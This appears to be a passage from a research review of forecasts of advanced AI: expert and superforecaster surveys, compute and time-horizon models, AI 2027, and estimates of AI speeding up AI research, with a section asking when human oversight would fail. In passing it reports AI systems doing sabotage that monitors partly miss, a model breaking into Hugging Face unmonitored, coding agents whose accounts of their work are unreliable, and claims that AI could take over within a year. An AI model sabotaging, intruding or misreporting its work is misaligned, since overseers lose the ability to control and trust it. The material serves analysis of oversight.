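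Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median date of 2050.

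The experts' date estimates assume that AGI arrives at some point, a condition that is easy to overlook. They gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes at all, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% point at around 2057. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

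A forecast of opinions can easily be mistaken for a forecast of events, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An answer of 23% could come from someone certain that 23% of members would choose it or from someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would, and only the second person thinks a majority might. The institute has since corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question on AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, though it still concerns what the panel will think.

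Two other groups expect powerful AI much sooner. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has an AGI question with four conditions and nearly 2,000 responses. The median answer was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It was once 50 years away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, whom the project AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter.

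| Group | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, survey on 2025 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

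Different definitions can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. The AI Digest question seems to include physical work, which makes the event harder to achieve, yet its respondents gave a date 20 years earlier. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad results, a common view among people who work on AI safety. At the early end of the range, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

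### How past forecasts turned out

Some narrower forecasts can already be scored, unlike a forecast for 2047. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with events. The coding forecast below comes from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and the last mathematics forecast comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports a result from a later AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024.

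| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022: 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | December 2024: median about 2054 | 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or gives substantial help | August–September 2025: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | 2026 |
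| 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | November–December 2025: end of 2030 | Shortly after the survey closed |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | April–May 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

All five errors were in the same direction, although the last was small enough that the forecast may look reasonable for May but not for December. A single surprise would be weak evidence, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The five errors also aren't independent, because faster general progress would affect all of them. But in the 2022 tournament, experts also gave only a 21–44% chance to the scores that AI reached on three academic tests, and superforecasters gave 7–20%.

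The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but AI has already produced such theorems. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

Some of the apparent error may come from the questions' rules. Several LEAP members gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a journal. The Riemann proof might not count because Alpöge guided Claude's approach. In June 2026, the question's 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035.

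The coding result is also noisier than it looks because the newest hard set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means the model solved five. A commenter on the institute's post noted that four earlier models had each solved only one problem, though together they had solved three different ones.

The AI Digest respondents did much better. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about one programming test (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

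There is only weak evidence that the AI Digest group's date of 2030 is more reliable than LEAP's 2050. Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether such scores lead to AI that can do every job.

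Forecasters also overestimated some changes, so the errors in the table don't reflect a general habit of underestimating technology. The AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to rise more than it did. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that machines would capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

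Simply moving the long-range dates earlier would not correct them. The forecast for major open problems in mathematics was about 28 years too late. Subtracting 28 years from 2047, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task, gives 2019, when no such machines existed. AI has also improved unusually fast in mathematics and programming, so forecasting errors in those fields are a poor guide to errors about other kinds of work.

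Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies had the best record over the past 18 months and were only slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. An error of up to a factor of three is more than slight, though it matters less over months than over decades. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

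### Questions about control and oversight

Few surveys cover whether people will be able to control advanced AI, and hardly any cover whether oversight will be adequate. One of the earliest exceptions is a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of the computer scientists who answered its question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

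In 2023 AI Impacts asked 661 researchers for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 51% gave at least 10%. A separate group answered a broader question about future AI advances causing the same outcome, and 47% gave at least 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

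Answers about very unlikely events are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of low-probability events. AI researchers may be less sensitive to wording, but their answers are better evidence of widespread concern than of the size of the risk.

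The question also combines a failure of control with a catastrophe. People could lose the ability to judge an AI system's work long before any disaster, or without one. Another question from 2023, about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, is more relevant to oversight. Sixty-one per cent of respondents considered this unlikely or very unlikely. If they are right, overseers in 2028 will still lack an important part of epistemic access.

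The LEAP questions closest to human oversight concern harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Neither forecast shows whether the experts expect humans to be able to oversee AI effectively. A faulty AI system in a power grid, for example, could cause such harm even if it were far less capable than the engineers responsible for it.

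Other recent surveys cover policy. Most of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) think AI governance is failing, and one of their main worries is that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different to measure a change in opinion, but the newer result would fit growing doubts about whether safeguards can keep up.

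The AI Security Institute's interviews with 25 experts dealt with oversight much more directly, but did not produce a date by which oversight would fail. A panel could supply one by forecasting something developers already measure. LEAP asks its members how long METR's time horizon will be at the end of the year. It could also ask what share of the strongest public model's staged sabotage a monitor will catch, with and without access to the model's reasoning. Researchers could tell within a year or two which forecasters had been right.

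## Timelines from trend extrapolation and quantitative models

A quantitative model calculates a date from stated inputs, such as the price of computing power or the length of task that AI can complete. Anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how far the date moves. This isn't always possible with a forecasting panel, whose members can give dates without explaining how they reached them. Most of the models' dates are for AI reaching some level of ability at work, and oversight could fail earlier or later than that.

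### Computing power and the human brain

The oldest method is to estimate how much computing the brain does and predict human-level AI for the year when that much becomes affordable. Erdil (2025) recalls in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

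The most detailed version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI means transformative AI). Cotra used six biological "anchors" to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The lowest is the computing one brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest is the computing that all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between are based on artificial neural networks of roughly brain-like size or on the size of the human genome. Cotra weighted the anchors and then estimated when a developer could afford the training, given that algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow.

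As a simplified example, suppose training needs 10³³ operations and the largest affordable run is 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, prices also halve every 2.5 years and budgets double every two years, the gap closes by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, which takes 23 years. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the projected date by only 2.6 years. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which at this rate moves the date by 43 years.

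Cotra's median was around 2050, and a 2022 update moved it to about 2040. The method's main weakness is that having enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to use it. Erdil argues that developers can already match the brain's computing for most tasks but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations of search, while AI developers had used perhaps 10³⁰ by 2025. If the amount they need is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between those figures, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a 3/15 = 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The even spread mainly reflects ignorance of how much search is needed, so the 10% is only a rough guide.

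### When automation speeds up research

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) lets AI change that rate. As AI takes over more tasks in hardware and software research, the research speeds up and produces AI that can take over even more. Davidson measured *takeoff* as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The central estimate was about three years.

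Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most five times as fast. At 95%, the limit would be 20 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when people do only a few of the tasks, which is also when they would have the least time to check the results.

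Li and colleagues, who modelled the race between oversight and capability, also examined how precisely a feedback model can date an explosion in AI capability. With their illustrative values and a doubling time of 4.5 months, capability reaches infinity after either 16.7 or 19 months, depending on how "doubling time" is interpreted. When they let improvements arrive at random, the date became a wide distribution, and the uncertainty did not shrink relative to the time remaining, even close to the event. They say these numbers are not forecasts.

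They also found that a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents capability from reaching infinity. Even so, with a three-month delay, the number of digits in the capability figure would eventually grow by about 39% every three months. As a warning about curves of this kind, Li and colleagues mention a 1960 study in which three researchers fitted one to two thousand years of population data and projected that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

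### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon gives a simpler forecast. The time until a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

A time horizon of one hour must double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to reach a work month of 167 hours. That takes about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 30 if it doubles every four.

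Requiring a higher success rate makes the projected date later. The table starts from a horizon of one hour at 50% success and assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long. It takes the 99% horizon to be 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, which follows from assuming a constant chance of failure per minute.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | Months at a seven-month doubling time | Months at a four-month doubling time |
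|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |
| 80% | 9.7 | 68 | 39 |
| 99% | 13.5 | 94 | 54 |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% adds three and a half years at the slower pace and two at the faster one. The difference may be much larger for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

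Recent progress fits the four-month doubling time better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-6 Astra was released 19 months later and, by METR's newer estimates, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. At that pace, two more doublings would bring the horizon to a work month in spring 2027. With a seven-month doubling time from February 2025, it would get there in mid-2029. However, METR mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long the longest tasks take people, so the last few doublings are much less certain than the early ones.

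### AI 2027 and the superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. By publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and others on the team had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

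*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers writing and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worthwhile.

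One of their two methods extrapolates the time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a 10-year horizon on METR's tasks, because real work is harder than those tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Each gave a 40–45% probability that growth would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that, for people at least, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

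The choice of curve matters more than the disagreement about the target:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

The superexponential curve has a serious flaw, because its forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today and so isn't really an extrapolation of the data. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. If AI in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the model would have it reaching the ten-year target less than four months later than it currently forecasts. Steadily shortening doubling times are plausible, but the 10% reduction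 is a judgement, and it largely determines the forecast in that version of the model.

The other method predicts when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for what those tasks leave out. For learning to work from a vague description without automatic tests, Lifland added 6 months, Jurkovic 3, and forecasters from FutureSearch 18. The forecasts also add time for handling large codebases, for cost and speed, and for unknown problems.

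| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's final forecast had an 80% range of 2026 to beyond 2050. FutureSearch (2025) later said it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Much of the disagreement was about work that has no automatic checks.

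### Revisions and a scorecard

Lifland revised the models in response to feedback, and by May 2025 the models' medians were 2029 and 2030 instead of 2027 and 2028. The team also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. In one example, the code calculated a speed-up of 3.06 times when it should have been 1.87. The bug had made the median about nine months too early.

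AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original in December. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used time horizons to estimate how capable such a system must be, and it also models how AI speeds up research before and after that point. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April these medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. His views had changed much more in earlier years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying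 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median for loosely comparable events went from perhaps 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020.

In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo's simple version assumes that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder needs an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

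The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because its participants were unrepresentative. An uplift of 1.04 would put the date in 2030.

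In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events, which few forecasters do in such detail. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a central trajectory from the actual model.

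By August 2026 the group put the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of that in *AI 2027*. The scenario's clearest miss was its prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which there was no sign of. A pace of 75% still puts full automation of coding in mid-2027.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In November the group moved its dates sharply earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

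Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

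| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

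The methods rely heavily on the same company's data and on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3 rather than 1.7. Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

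Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to

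√(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must then increase 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the required increase at about 10 times. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

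### Bottlenecks in experiments and data

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that forecasters have overreacted. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done should give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to the old trend would halve the labour uplift needed, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. Such growth can't continue indefinitely without more chips, whereas uplift from AI might reinforce itself.

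Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. He calculates that if the uplift were even seven-fold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI. That implies an uplift of about 1.3-fold, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

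This is probably the best evidence against the highest figures, but it isn't directly comparable to them. OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding, so the 1.3 figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher than 1.3, but still far below seven.

His most important objection concerns the step after automated research. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data to become excellent at law, medicine or management, where data takes time to collect and answers can't be graded automatically. METR's report has no evidence about this step. Lifland also thinks data could be a bottleneck and lengthens his forecast slightly because of it.

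Trust might be another bottleneck. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggests that productivity gains from coding agents could stall if the agents' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill. An engineer who can't rely on an agent's account of what it did has to check the work, which uses up the time the agent saved. Poor alignment would then slow the growth of capabilities as well as making them more dangerous.

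### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for a slow path is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect adoption of AI to be slower still where mistakes can kill people, because users need evidence of reliability that they can get only by using it cautiously. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

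Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that controlling an AI system requires matching its intelligence. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that people decide how much of it a system gets. Engineers already control dangerous machinery and software without having to outthink it, using limited permissions, audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and formal verification. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, much as a crane operator directs a machine far stronger than any person.

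As of 2026, this view's expectation for the whole economy has held up, since effects on output and employment remain small. But AI adoption in software has been much faster than the electric-motor example would suggest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion about nine months after its release.

The evidence is mixed for the claim that people can control AI without matching its intelligence. Lean's proof checkers are a clear example of such control. But in one test, monitoring actions alone missed nearly half of the sabotage, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that control can be possible, but it doesn't establish whether companies in a hurry will pay for it.

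Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI companies. A hospital may wait ten years for evidence that a system is reliable, but a developer can use a new model for research the week it is ready. AI research could therefore outpace the people reviewing it even if the economy changed gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most workplaces but wrong about AI companies, where a loss of oversight would matter most.

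### What current tasks leave out

Erdil argues that gradual forecasts tend to go wrong because they start from what AI can already do. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do. It did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

Erdil mainly criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%), which gives 4.6% of tasks, and then applies a modest cost saving to those tasks. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a better version of 2024's chatbots, but not for systems that will do things those chatbots could not do at all.

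The argument is persuasive about the range of tasks AI will eventually do, but much less so about timing. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and the time-horizon trend has done well there. For new abilities, a forecaster has to fall back on something like the brain calculation, with its 15 orders of magnitude. This probably means that a system may acquire an ability nobody was tracking, which a monitoring plan based on a list of today's abilities would miss.

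### Would oversight fail at these milestones?

None of the milestones is defined by what overseers can do, so each has to be translated.

| Milestone | What it would mean for an overseer |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Very little by itself, since it is defined by effects on society |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | Half of the longest attempts fail, and someone has to find out which |
| Superhuman coder | Far more code than people can read, though engineers might understand any given part |
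| Automated coder | Engineers add little to the coding, but could still be useful as reviewers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | People may not be able to judge which experiments are worth running or what the results mean |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | People are worse at reviewing too, and depend on mechanical checks, limited permissions or trusted AI |

The superhuman coder is the clearest case of oversight failing because there is too much work to review. If there were 30 times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer, they would produce 900 days of expert work per engineer every day. The engineers could not read it all, however well they understood it. The superhuman AI researcher is more worrying because research directions are much harder to test than code.

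Oversight could also fail well before any of these dates. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, though it had not reached the later milestones in the table. Apart from Li and colleagues' race model, the forecasting models discussed here have no variable for how well people can oversee AI. These models include no estimate of how much of an AI's reasoning a monitor can read, how long a review takes, or how many errors reviewers catch, so they can't predict when oversight will fail even if their other inputs are right.

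Some forecasters have predicted a loss of control directly, without a quantitative model. In 2020 Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on a "point of no return" by 2030. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. These claims are more relevant to oversight than a date for automated coding, but they are personal judgements whose reasoning outsiders can't check.

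The models also leave out how people might respond. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A mandatory wait between generations of AI systems, or an agreement to stop until monitoring improves, would make the predicted dates wrong without being evidence against the model.
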